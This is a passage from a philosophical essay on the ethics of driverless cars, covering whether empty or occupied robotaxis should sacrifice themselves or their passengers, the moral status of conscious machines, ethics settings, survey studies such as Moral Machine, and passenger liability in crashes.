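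The car's users would probably lose least. A customer may have to wait longer for a car, and future customers will pay for the wrecks through their fares. If each wreck costs $150,000 and the company loses one car this way every ten million miles (both numbers are invented), the rule adds 1.5 cents to the cost of each mile. A user would have a stronger complaint if the law held her responsible for the killing, but it would be odd to blame somebody who was standing at the kerb when it happened.

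### Whether the car may kill him

So far, the question has been whether the car must intervene, assuming that it may. Woollard deliberately sets aside whether it may. A human driver might be permitted to kill the motorcyclist without being required to, largely because of what she would lose by doing so. An empty car has nothing of its own to lose, so if its makers and owners can reasonably bear their losses, it seems hard to grant that the car may kill the motorcyclist but deny that it must.

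That is a reason to be careful about granting it. Keeling doesn't say whether the motorcyclist would survive sliding into the crowd. If he would die anyway, hitting him shortens his life by a few seconds and saves everyone else; otherwise, the car would be killing a man who could have lived. Keeling also doesn't say why he is skidding. He may have lost some of his claim to protection if he was racing down a shopping street, but not if he hit a patch of oil.

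Unlike the large man on the footbridge, who endangers nobody, the motorcyclist is about to crash into people, and the car would be stopping him rather than using him to stop something else. This makes killing him easier to defend, but he may still have done nothing wrong. Lawlor, who opposes even a swerve that puts others at risk, would presumably object more strongly to a car that accelerates into a man when it could safely brake.

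John Harris, whose argument Nyholm reports, objects to cars that "target" some people in a crash. He finds it highly problematic for a machine to judge who lives and who dies, and thinks society should settle such matters by slow and careful legal and moral deliberation. But a legislature could deliberate for years and still decide that empty cars may hit skidding motorcyclists to save a crowd, even though a car would apply that rule in half a second. The harder objection is that the rule would single out the motorcyclist to die. Whether saving the crowd could justify that depends on the claims of the motorcyclist and of the people in the crowd.

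### An empty car that wrecks only itself

The case is simpler if saving people doesn't involve killing anyone. Suppose the brakes of an empty parked lorry fail on a hill, and it rolls towards three people at a bus stop. An empty robotaxi at the next junction could drive into its path. The collision would stop the lorry and wreck the robotaxi, but nobody would be hurt.

If a woman were sitting in the robotaxi and the collision would probably kill her, she would be free to stay where she was, just as Bob is free to drive past the rolling boulder. But if she were standing safely on the pavement and could use her phone to send her empty car into the lorry's path, she would surely have to do it, because a car is not worth three lives. The robotaxi's owner is in much the same position, except that she isn't there, so she, the designers and the regulator have to decide beforehand.

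Still, the car may be her only source of income, and she could fairly ask why she should pay for the rescue when a larger company whose cars happened to be elsewhere pays nothing. This is a good argument for sharing the cost through insurance or a public fund, but not for letting the three people die. The technical objection is more serious, because a car that can't tell a runaway lorry from one that is braking late may cause the sort of crash it was supposed to prevent. If engineers can't make the behaviour reliable, they should leave it out to protect other people on the road.

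The car should be built to stop the lorry if this can be made reliable, even though it has no passenger who could have a duty to do so. The human thesis easily accounts for this. The people at the bus stop have a strong claim to help, the owner would lose only property, and the owner, the designers and the regulator can arrange the help.

### What people owe the car

The discussion so far has not considered whether wrecking the robotaxi would be unfair to it. The reason, at least for present machines, is List's view that a machine without consciousness can have only derivative rights, which depend on the interests of beings that matter in themselves. In a thin sense, a right is only a power or permission to do or claim something, and we can then ask what justifies it. A human right is justified because its holder matters, whereas a derivative right must be justified by some other good that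 it promotes.

A city might give robotaxis a legal right against vandalism because this would benefit their owners and riders. The right would apply only where that justification does, so it would protect a car from a teenager with a brick but wouldn't be a reason to reject a rule that saves three people. Woollard similarly can't see why beings that matter in themselves would benefit if driverless cars had a right over their own bodies that conflicted with a requirement to prevent deaths.

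List suspects that machines with limited autonomy should not have even derivative rights, although more capable ones might. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. On List's view, this status would also be derivative. It might change who pays after a crash, but it wouldn't make the robot's destruction a loss to the robot.

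List chooses consciousness as the test for moral status after considering two others. If moral status depended on the capacity to pursue goals and make judgements, a machine as capable as a person would have a person's status even if it felt nothing. If it depended on being human, great apes could have no rights for their own sake, and he finds such a test arbitrary. A test of consciousness, or the potential for it, covers babies, cats, dogs and bats, but not companies. He claims only that meeting this test is necessary for moral status, not that it is enough.

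Even this is controversial. List cites Silver, who argues that corporations should have a certain moral status. *AI, Consciousness, and Moral Disorientation*, a talk at a symposium on machine consciousness, criticizes most research in the field for focusing on too narrow a form of consciousness.

### A taxi that can suffer

List calls a conscious machine "very hypothetical", but doesn't rule one out. He thinks computers modelled on the brain's networks of neurons might have the integrated processing that conventional ones lack. Suppose a company puts such a computer in its robotaxis. Damage now hurts the car, but the car cannot judge anything to be right or wrong. This makes it, like the horses that used to pull cabs, a moral patient but not a moral agent.

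If a horse-drawn cab were at the junction when the lorry started to roll, most people would think it right to send the horse into the lorry's path if that were the only way to save the three people, but not to save a shop window. They would look for another way first, and call a vet if the horse survived. A robotaxi that could suffer would have a similar claim. People might be justified in wrecking it to save three lives, but not to save a window. Woollard's question about who bears the burden would then have a new answer, because the rescue would harm the car itself.

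This claim cannot come from passengers, because there are none. It doesn't come from the owner either. She may be willing to let the car suffer, but the car would have a claim against her too, just as a horse has a claim against an owner who beats it.

A defender of the human thesis can reply that the duty not to cause needless suffering is a principle about people, and that it applies to the car because of an ordinary fact about the car, that it can suffer. The rule that robotaxis should brake for dogs rests on a human duty in the same way. This reply accounts for what people must do, but it doesn't explain why they must do it. In the hospital case, the designer had her duty because a human being, the pedestrian, had a claim over his own body. In this case, the claim that explains the duty belongs to the machine.

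The dog is somewhat of a problem for the human thesis, because the duty to spare it rests on the dog's interests. The defender could widen the thesis to cover principles about animals and human beings. But he can't widen it to cover the machine's own claims without giving up the view that all principles about machines come from principles about somebody else. The new principle would be specific to machines, even though a more general principle about suffering would also protect horses.

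The principle would affect how the car should behave as well as how people should treat it. Engineers could otherwise program an empty car to wreck itself to save a shop window, but under the principle they would have to program it not to, for the car's own sake.

List adds that we would need norms about whether to bring such beings into existence at all. For taxis, the question seems fairly easy. If a company can buy a car that feels nothing and drives equally well, it has no good reason to build one that will suffer when it stops a lorry.

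## A car that puts its passengers first

At the Paris Motor Show in 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, said that in a crash that was bound to kill somebody, the company's future driverless cars would "save the one in the car." According to *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016), he reasoned that crashes are chaotic, and that if a car sacrificed its passengers for people on the pavement, what happened to those people next would be unpredictable. He concluded that the car should protect the people over whose safety it has most control.

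Later that month Daimler, which then owned Mercedes, disowned the remark. In a statement that Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints in full, Daimler said that "neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives". It added that it had never decided in favour of a car's occupants, that German law does not permit deciding for one person and against another, and that the press had misquoted it. The misquotation claim is hard to assess. Motor Authority's *Mercedes denies claims its self-driving cars will prioritize own occupants* traces the story to a magazine report of 7 October. But Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, had described the same policy two days earlier, and Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* printed the same words from von Hugo. Mercedes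 complained that some of his words were missing, and they could be missing from every version.

Von Hugo's reason doesn't support the policy very well. Unlike a pedestrian, a passenger has a seat belt, an airbag and a steel frame to protect her. If a car should save whoever it can be surest of saving, it will sometimes have to hit a wall to avoid a pedestrian.

A better defence of the policy is also the best case for the passenger thesis. Morality doesn't ordinarily require anyone to die for strangers. Eggert, who does not defend selfish cars, grants that a person may generally refuse to give up her own life even if that is the only way to save five strangers. Suppose a woman is riding in the robotaxi that could save the three people at the bus stop from the runaway lorry. If she were driving, she would be free to stay out of the lorry's path, and it would be strange if she lost that freedom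 by letting a machine drive. So the car may refuse the sacrifice on her behalf, just as a lawyer may turn down an offer that her client is free to refuse.

This argument has some force, because the same car with no passenger ought to block the lorry. The passenger is the only difference between the two cases, so facts about her seem to settle what the car may do.

But it doesn't justify everything von Hugo described. Being free not to rescue people doesn't make it permissible to kill them, so Bob may drive past the rolling boulder but may not push one onto Victor. Running over a pedestrian because braking would endanger the car's passenger needs some other defence, and the hospital cases suggest there isn't one. Some philosophers go further and think that a car's users should bear more of the risk it creates than bystanders do. The passenger thesis is most plausible when the car did not create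 the danger and the only question is whether it must help.

### Carried into the path of the lorry

Woollard considers a case of this kind by changing Keeling's motorcycle example so that the car would prevent the crash by putting itself in the way, at some risk to its passenger. She has a strong intuition that requiring the passenger to sacrifice herself would be too demanding, but she then points out that nobody is asking the passenger to do so. A driver who blocks the lorry has to turn the wheel and press the accelerator, knowing that she may die, whereas the passenger does nothing and may even sleep through it.

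On Woollard's account, the permission to allow harm protects people from normative imposition, such as being required to put their bodies at others' service. The passenger in the robotaxi faces a kind of causal imposition instead, because somebody has put the car at the service of the people at the bus stop while she is shut inside it, and the car moves her with it. Nobody is requiring her to help, so she needs a constraint against other people harming her in this way rather than a permission to refuse help.

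The two protections can lead to different conclusions. A permission leaves the choice to the person who has it, so a driver may stay where she is or block the lorry, and we would admire her if she blocked it. A constraint forbids others to make that choice for her. So if Woollard is right, the car's designers may not build it to block the lorry without the passenger's consent, at least when this would put her in serious danger. This is a stronger claim than that the car may decline to block the lorry. A brave passenger could consent before the journey, but a baby could not, and it is doubtful that his parents could consent for him.

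The constraint presumably has limits. If blocking the lorry would only bruise the passenger, the car should surely block it, since three lives matter more than a bruise and a driver would have had to accept the bruise herself.

Woollard thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm here takes on elements of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. She suggests a version of the footbridge case in which the man on the bridge is inside a large metal sphere, and the sphere's weight, rather than his own, would stop the trolley.

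Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a similar case from a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. An empty self-driving car has lost its brakes and is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to send a very small self-driving car, carrying one passenger, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think it would be wrong to sacrifice the passenger, just as it is wrong to push the man off the bridge.

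Their verdict seems right, but the doctrine of double effect doesn't easily explain it. On the footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley, whereas the small car would have worked about as well without its passenger. His death is a side effect of using the car, like the deaths of the civilians near the weapons factory. If sending the car is still wrong, a broader principle must explain why, perhaps that nobody may use a thing to help others while treating the person inside it as if he were not there. Woollard allows that some other principle may have to replace the doctrine.

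In a sense, the passenger thesis survives Woollard's argument. It covers what passengers are liable to suffer as well as what they may do, and its defender can say that this passenger is not liable to be hit by a lorry for the sake of strangers. But her freedom to refuse a rescue, which made the thesis attractive, is no longer part of the explanation. Her claim against the people who build and run the car is much like that of the pedestrian trapped in the road, since each can object to what other people would do to them with a car. Her claim is therefore no reason for the car to put her ahead of someone it might run over.

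### What a state owes to everyone on the road

Eggert has a different reason for doubting that a car may favour its passengers as they may favour themselves. Individuals may, within limits, protect themselves at the expense of others, but states must regard all their citizens' lives as equally valuable. If the state decides how driverless cars distribute risk, it may have to make them minimise harm impartially, even though no private person is obliged to do that. Eggert calls this the problem of partiality and does not try to solve it. She concludes only that if a car may not do for its passengers what they may do for themselves, then the principles for cars differ from the principles for people.

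It isn't obvious that a state must forbid cars that favour their passengers. One way to treat people equally is to give them all the same permission. A state lets parents spend more on their own children than on other people's, and this doesn't mean it values some children more than others. It could similarly let everyone travel in such a car. But somebody who always walks would gain nothing from this permission and would face a higher risk because other people used it. That is a good reason for the state to refuse, but it depends on how the policy would affect people, not on the mere fact that the state must be impartial.

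Eggert thinks that the principles for machines diverge in a second way, by differing between kinds of machine. She argues that a driverless car must aim to minimise harm overall, while an autonomous weapon must attack only people who are liable to attack. Many philosophers believe that the principles for people don't vary like this, so that whatever makes it permissible to harm an attacker at home also makes it permissible in war. On Eggert's view, the principles for cars and weapons differ from each other, as well as from those for drivers and soldiers respectively. She calls this "double divergence" and suggests that what such machines do may be a moral domain of its own.

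If she is right, there may be machine-specific principles, and the human thesis would be false. But she seems to be comparing very general principles about when harming is permissible, which she says apply to people everywhere, with something closer to working instructions, which she says differ between cars and weapons. People's working instructions also vary. For example, soldiers need instructions about whom they may shoot, and drivers don't.

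A driverless army lorry delivering food in a friendly town is a military machine, but it should brake for a child just as a robotaxi should. If the army fitted it with an automatic gun, the lorry would also need rules about whom to fire at, and it would still have to brake for the child. The rules depend on what the machine is doing, not on whether it is a car or a weapon. The same general principles about who is liable to harm could underlie all of these rules.

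Eggert's contrast between passengers and cars is more convincing, but a similar contrast arises among people. A father whose daughter is trapped in a burning building with two strangers may go to her first, but a fire brigade could not adopt a rule that its officers rescue their own relatives first. Officers act for the public, so they owe everyone in the building the same concern. They are still human beings, and nobody infers that fire brigades are subject to principles that don't derive from principles about people. If a driverless car has to be impartial, this may likewise be because a regulator approved it on behalf of everyone who uses the road.

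Eggert anticipates a reply like this, and says that even if people design these machines and can be held accountable for them, this doesn't settle which principles the machines should follow. She is right about accountability, since we can know who must compensate a victim without knowing what the car should have done. But a regulator's duty of equal concern applies before anyone crashes, and it is a reason to choose one rule for cars over another. The argument from partiality therefore counts against the passenger thesis, since the passenger's own freedom doesn't determine what the car may do, but it doesn't count against the human thesis.

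### Who should choose the setting?

In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed giving each car an "ethical knob" that would let its passengers decide how partial it should be. The settings would range from putting other people first to putting the passengers first, with equal weight for everyone in the middle.

The knob suits the passenger thesis because a passenger who sets it to protect her has chosen that the car should do so, even by harming someone else. But people can only delegate what they may do themselves. If she may not drive over a pedestrian to save her own life, setting a knob the day before doesn't make it permissible.

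Gogoll and Müller think the law should choose the car's setting, and that even selfish people should want it to. They argue that personal settings would probably create a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, which reports experiments on how the likelihood of injury affects people's choices, uses the same model.

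Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises an example of Gogoll and Müller's with three people and two cars, in which everyone is equally likely to be in either car. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 if the cars have selfish settings and 1 if the law requires every car to minimise harm. We can reproduce these figures by supposing that one car carries one person and the other carries two, that the people in one of the cars must die, and that each car is equally likely to decide which. A selfish car saves its own occupants, so one person dies half the time and two people die the other half. A car that minimises deaths always saves the two people who are together, so one person dies.

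The same assumptions show why people would not arrive at the safer arrangement by themselves. Suppose that a woman called Johanna is one of the three. Her chance of dying in such a dilemma depends on her own setting and on the setting the other two choose:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 2 in 6 | 4 in 6 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1 in 6 | 3 in 6 |

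Johanna's setting makes a difference only when she is travelling alone and her car is the one that decides, which happens one time in six. A selfish setting then saves her and kills the other two. It therefore lowers her risk by 1 in 6 whatever the others have chosen, so if she cares only about her own safety, she will choose it. The others will reason the same way, and all three will face a risk of 3 in 6. If they had all chosen to minimise deaths, the risk would have been 2 in 6. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should make every car minimise harm for everyone affected.

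The example depends heavily on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to be in either car. Suppose that Johanna always travels alone. If both cars have selfish settings, she dies only when the other car decides, which is half the time. Under the mandatory setting, she dies every time because her car always has fewer people in it. Someone who drives to work alone therefore has less reason to vote for this law than a family of five. Gogoll and Müller note that the law might encourage people to share cars, but think it unlikely that many would pay strangers to ride with them for safety.

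Pedestrians are a more serious problem for the argument. They have no setting to choose, so they can offer drivers nothing in return for restraint. In a note, Gogoll and Müller leave open whether the car should minimise harm to pedestrians as well as to people in vehicles. A bargain for drivers' mutual benefit would give drivers no reason to protect people who never get into a car. The law should surely protect those people anyway, because they have a claim not to be killed.

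Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. He thinks cars should have no programmed rules for choosing one life over another. One of his objections to selfish settings, a Kantian one, is that a person who programs her car to sacrifice anyone else to save her uses other people merely as means, since she can't presume their consent. The objection fits his example of a car that runs into someone to avoid crashing into the back of a truck, if hitting that person is what stops the car. But a pedestrian who is simply in the way is of no use to the passenger, and running him over is wrong whether or not anyone is using him.

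Bracanović argues that mandatory settings would let the state take over life-and-death decisions that people should make for themselves, and that a majority vote could not make this right. He also argues that such a policy might do harm by frightening people, and compares it to John Harris's imaginary "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random to be killed for their organs. The comparison exaggerates the likely fear. The lottery kills people who would otherwise have been safe, but many of those at risk from a mandatory setting are already in danger on the road, and the setting may lower their overall chance of dying.

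An ethics commission of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, appointed by Germany's transport ministry, took a similar view to Bracanović's. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with one of the members, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Bracanović quotes the commission's 2017 report as finding it impermissible "to sacrifice one person in order to save several others". The commission also objected that it would be paternalistic for a state to prescribe the correct choice in such cases. This is close to what Daimler had said the year before.

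But a car with no rule about whose life to save will still endanger some people more than others. Hölzer points out that sensors have more trouble detecting small people, such as children, and that a system trained on too few examples of some group may recognise its members less reliably. Engineers also have to decide how hard a car should brake when it isn't sure what is ahead. If they favour a smooth ride, they shift some risk from the people inside to the people outside, though they may not have considered whose life matters more. Hölzer, who argues that cars should brake by default rather than swerve, concludes that policymakers must decide how much unequal treatment to accept. Companies face the same decision even if they sincerely refuse to weigh lives.

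### What people say they want

A few months before von Hugo's remark, *Science* published a study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan that helps to explain why carmakers find the subject awkward. The researchers ran six online surveys of about 1,900 people in the United States. In one, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But as Morris reports, most people said they would not buy a car that might risk their own lives to save others. When the researchers asked about a law that would make cars minimise deaths, respondents put their likelihood of buying such a car at 21 out of 100, compared with 59 for an unregulated one. Bracanović cites another poll, in which 64% said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves.

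The Moral Machine study, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, was far larger. Visitors to a website saw 13 imagined crashes in each session and chose whom the car should kill in each one. The crashes varied in nine respects, including the number, age and social status of the people at risk and whether they were in the car or on foot. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. They calculated how much each feature changed the chance that participants would spare someone. Belonging to the larger group raised it by about 50 percentage points. Being a pedestrian rather than a passenger raised it by only about 10, so participants leaned slightly against the policy von Hugo had described.

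Later work suggests that some of these preferences came from the design of the Moral Machine, in which participants had to favour one side. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a much smaller study, with fewer than a thousand people, that added the option of treating both sides equally. According to Hölzer, the share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% when this option was available.

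The preference for saving more people may be just as fragile. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save the larger group when they could choose equal treatment, and that 17.9% preferred equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and found that the two figures appear to be swapped. If he is right, about four in five participants chose equal treatment when it was offered. Even then, it isn't clear what they wanted, because treating two people and one person equally could mean tossing a coin, staying in lane, or refusing to answer the question.

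People's answers also depend on whose position they consider. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which participants who were led to think about a crash as either the passenger or the pedestrian became more willing to sacrifice the other.

Frank and colleagues call this a bias, which is fair if the question is how engineers should build cars for everybody. The right answer to that question can't depend on whether the person answering imagines being a passenger or a pedestrian. But if people take the question to be what they would do to stay alive, we should expect their answers to differ. A passenger and a pedestrian may each be free to favour themselves to some extent, so neither should write the rule alone.

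Some philosophers think surveys should nonetheless help decide the rule. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane have proposed a method in which policymakers first discard public preferences that reflect prejudice or a badly designed study. They then adjust the remaining preferences and the leading moral theories to fit each other. Paulo and Kirchmair adopt this method for driverless cars. Hölzer is sympathetic, but warns that data about how people judge cannot show that their judgments are justified. He also wants the surveys to cover things that cars can actually do. Current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are ahead.

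The original trolley cases illustrate Hölzer's warning about justification. He reports a study in which about 90% of people thought it permissible to pull the switch. Thomson, who invented the case of the bystander, once agreed with them but later came to think that the bystander may not pull it. The majority's view is a reason for her to check her argument, but it doesn't refute it. Answers about buying cars are even weaker evidence, because someone can want a car that puts its passengers first without believing that it would be right to have one, as many people in the surveys by Bonnefon and his colleagues seem to have done.

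Surveys can, however, help a regulator predict what a rule would do. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a survey in Britain and Japan. Most Japanese respondents preferred cars that put pedestrians first, while British respondents were divided. In the combined sample, every mandatory setting attracted fewer potential buyers than a driverless car whose setting the researchers had not specified. The paper infers that if driverless cars prevent enough crashes, a law requiring them to save the most lives could lead to more deaths, because fewer people would buy them. It therefore suggests that personal settings might save more lives, at least at first.

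This challenges Gogoll and Müller, whose calculation assumed that people would use the cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mandatory setting saved ten lives a year in dilemmas but kept enough people in ordinary cars to cause fifty more deaths. A regulator who considered only the dilemmas would have made the roads more dangerous. But questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what people will do once they are used to the cars. A robotaxi passenger also buys only a journey, and may never ask about the car's setting.

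Even if the prediction were accurate, it would bear on what the regulator should allow, not on what a passenger may have her car do. A government may have good reasons to tolerate selfish settings for a few years while people get used to driverless cars. But if a passenger turned her knob to the selfish end during those years and a pedestrian died as a result, the pedestrian would still have had a claim against her choosing that setting.

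## A passenger whose car threatens a bystander

In a case philosophers call Conscientious Driver, a man keeps his car in good order and always drives carefully. One day freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian. It will kill her unless she blows it up, with him inside, using an explosive she happens to be carrying. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, argues that she may do this and that she would not wrong him by doing it.

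If a robotaxi went out of control in the same way, the person inside would be a passenger. If she were liable to harm, as McMahan thinks the driver is, that fact about her would be a reason to build the car to hit a wall instead of the pedestrian.

### Liable but not to blame

McMahan doesn't claim that the driver deserves to die. If the driver deserved to die, there would be a reason to kill him even when nobody was in danger. But if his car stopped by itself, hurting him would be plainly wrong.

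On McMahan's account, a person is liable if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an action that in fact lacked justification. The driver's decision to go out was reasonable given what he knew, but the facts did not justify it, since the car was about to fail. Otsuka (2013) describes the general view in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, on which a person who is responsible for a threat is liable even if he is not to blame, and a person who is not responsible is immune.

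McMahan explains what responsibility requires by comparing the driver with other people. A fat man whom a villain pushes off a cliff towards someone lying below isn't responsible for the threat he poses, because he isn't acting. A man who presses a button on his phone, not knowing that a villain has connected it to a bomb, is acting, but he isn't responsible because he could not have foreseen the danger. The driver chose to drive a two-ton car for his own purposes, knowing there was a tiny chance he would lose control of it. McMahan also requires the right sort of causal connection between the act and the harm. A murderer's mother could have foreseen a tiny chance that her child would grow up to kill, but McMahan thinks the connection between having a child and the child's later crime is of the wrong sort to make her responsible. He doesn't say which sorts are right, which makes his account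 harder to apply to passengers.

McMahan admits that the difference between the driver and the pedestrian is "of comparatively slight moral significance". She too could have avoided the crash, by staying at home. But the driver put other people at far more risk by driving than she did by walking. Since death can't be divided between them, McMahan thinks it fair that the driver should bear all of the harm. If the pedestrian could save herself by injuring him and accepting a minor injury of her own, she might have to do that instead of killing him.

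Critics think this is too little to justify killing a careful driver. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) reports Seth Lazar's objection that the pedestrian could also foresee that a car might go out of control near her. If they share responsibility for the situation, it is unclear why they shouldn't toss a coin. Kimberly Ferzan holds that only a blameworthy person can be liable. Jonathan Quong argues that careful driving benefits people so much that nobody has a right that others refrain from it. He contrasts the driver with a householder who is about to shoot a harmless stranger because she reasonably mistakes him for his twin, an escaped murderer. The householder treats the stranger as if he had lost his right to live. The driver doesn't treat anybody that way, so Quong thinks the householder is liable and the driver isn't. David Clark replies that people can also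 become liable by being mistaken about whether their actions endanger anyone.

Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, takes a middle position, on which a person is liable only to the harm she threatens multiplied by her degree of responsibility. If a driver is 10% responsible for a threatened death, she is liable to a harm a tenth as bad as death, perhaps a broken leg. Bazargan justifies the rest of the harm to her as a lesser evil than letting the pedestrian die. On the usual view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, harming someone as the lesser evil requires the good achieved to be substantially greater than the harm. The margin here looks thin, because the rest of the harm is nine tenths as bad as the death it prevents.

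McMahan himself says that most of us have only weak or doubtful intuitions about the driver and need a theory to guide us. Any argument from drivers to passengers therefore starts from a disputed case.

### From driving to riding

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, replaces the driver with a man called Jerry, who keeps his self-driving car well maintained and updated. Freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside, and each course is very likely to kill. Kauppinen argues that it should go into the ravine:

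1. A person who chooses to use a self-driving car knows, or should know, that this may put an innocent person at risk of serious harm. If she had a reasonable alternative, she is at least minimally responsible for the situation that results.
2. Anyone who is minimally responsible for such a situation is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So even a careful user is liable, though only to a low degree.
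4. Somebody sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
5. If a third party can direct an unavoidable risk towards either a liable person or one who isn't liable, she must direct it towards the liable one, unless something else, such as a special obligation or a looming catastrophe, outweighs this.
6. The programmer is, and should be, such a third party.
7. So the programmer must make the car direct the risk, or the larger share of it, towards its user by default.

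Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin would deny the first step. They say that a user whose car crashes has done only what other users do and was unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may clear Jerry of blame but not of liability. This is a fair answer if McMahan is right about the driver, but not if Lazar or Quong is.

The sixth step makes the rule for the car stricter than the rule for a person. Kauppinen imagines a careful driver, Sherry, who must choose between hitting a sunbather and steering into a ravine. He leaves open whether she may save herself, since morality perhaps lets people favour their own lives. But a bystander who could steer her car by remote control would have to send it into the ravine, and Jerry's programmer is in the bystander's position. So Jerry's liability helps settle what the car should do, but any freedom he would have had to save himself does not. This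 is awkward for the passenger thesis, which needs both to help settle what the car should do.

### What the rule costs

A rule that minimises expected harm can require the opposite. Suppose a robotaxi with one adult passenger skids on ice. It can steer into a wall, with a 30% chance of killing the passenger, or slide onto the pavement, with a 20% chance of killing a pedestrian. These numbers are invented. Kauppinen suggests that when the passenger's liability is low, the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of risking the passenger's life rather than the pedestrian's.

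| Rule | Passenger's risk of death | Pedestrian's risk of death | Expected deaths in 1,000 such skids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | 0% | 20% | 200 |
| Always shift the risk to the passenger | 30% | 0% | 300 |
| Choose at random, 4 to 1 | 24% | 4% | 280 |

If the car shifts the risk to the passenger, a hundred more people die in a thousand skids. Kauppinen can accept this, because he thinks we should minimise harm only among people whose rights are equally intact. McMahan similarly thinks that a victim should break the arm of a liable attacker rather than do less harm to an innocent bystander. The rules won't often conflict so sharply, since the car protects its passenger. If hitting the wall carried a 5% risk for the passenger and mounting the pavement a 40% risk for the bystander, the car should hit the wall under both rules.

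The random choice is an ingenious answer to McMahan's point that the harm can't be divided. It lets two people share the risk of death when only one of them would die, and a car, unlike a frightened driver, can randomise. It is a weighted version of Lazar's coin toss. But if the moral difference between passenger and pedestrian is as slight as McMahan says, it is hard to see why the odds should be 4 to 1 rather than 11 to 9. It is also unclear what the car should do if hitting the wall were 90% likely to kill the passenger and driving onto the pavement only 1% likely to kill a pedestrian. Kauppinen's requirement is only presumptive and should ideally reflect degrees of liability, so he need not hold that the car should hit the wall when its passenger is barely liable, but he doesn't say when the presumption stops applying.

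### Three men jump over a wall

Sometimes the people outside the vehicle are the liable ones. In a case that Kauppinen calls Reckless, Tom, Dick and Harry are racing each other home and jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. She can't stop in time, so she must either hit the three of them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer at Sven, even though this would put one life at risk instead of three. The runners don't deserve to die, but they chose to take a risk that Sven didn't take.

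He contrasts them with three marathon runners who follow misleading signs off the closed route and jump over a barrier in front of a car. The runners had every reason to think there was no traffic, so they are no more liable than the man on the pavement. The driver should therefore steer towards him to save the three.

Kauppinen's account of responsibility has three conditions: the person was in a position to know that her action might create a dangerous situation, she could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice, and she acted voluntarily. Tom, Dick and Harry meet all three. The marathon runners fail the first. If Tom and his friends had been running from a terrorist attack, they would have failed the second.

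A car's sensors would register much the same thing in all these cases, namely three people suddenly in the road. Kauppinen thinks people are fairly good at telling recklessness from innocent error, and that current and near-future machines can't do it in real time. He wrote this when self-driving cars still occasionally had trouble telling a red light from a green one, and a newer system may well recognise a runner's race number. But it also has to determine whether the signs were misleading, which may not be visible from the road. A human driver with half a second to react won't know that either, so Kauppinen probably overstates the human advantage in emergencies.

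He concludes that driverless cars may save many lives and still not save "the right lives", which is a reason to limit their use around people but not a decisive one. He considers a compromise in which human drivers take over in crowded places, which would probably mean more accidents but fewer injuries to people who had done nothing to incur them. This would not work in a robotaxi whose only occupant is asleep. Lawlor's rule that a car should not swerve if this puts others at risk would protect Sven without requiring the car to judge anyone, but it would also make the car hit the marathon runners.

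### Passengers who hardly chose

Jerry is an unusually convenient passenger for Kauppinen's argument because he is an adult, owns the car and looks after it, and could presumably have stayed at home.

Suppose instead that the passenger is a six-year-old whose mother has sent her to a swimming lesson. She did not voluntarily take a risk, so on Kauppinen's conditions she isn't liable. Her mother may be liable, but she isn't in the car. On the blog Practical Ethics, Roger Crisp defended a rule like Kauppinen's on different grounds. He considered a car that must either hit a child at the mouth of a tunnel or swerve and kill its user. He argued that many people think it would be wrong for a driver to hit the child, but few think it would be wrong for a driver to sacrifice herself, so the cautious choice is to swerve, and cars should do the same. A reader objected that the car might also contain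 a child, who should not have to die for being inside it rather than on the road.

If neither the child nor the pedestrian is liable, Kauppinen falls back on minimising harm. The car on the ice would then hit the wall if its passenger were an adult but slide onto the pavement if the passenger were a child. The pedestrian's safety would depend on a stranger's age. A broader idea of liability might avoid this result. As Bazargan notes, Victor Tadros thinks that even an unconscious man whom a tornado has flung at someone can be liable to some harm, because he would have a duty to bear it if he were able. But a duty to bear some harm does not obviously include a duty to die, especially when the passenger is six years old.

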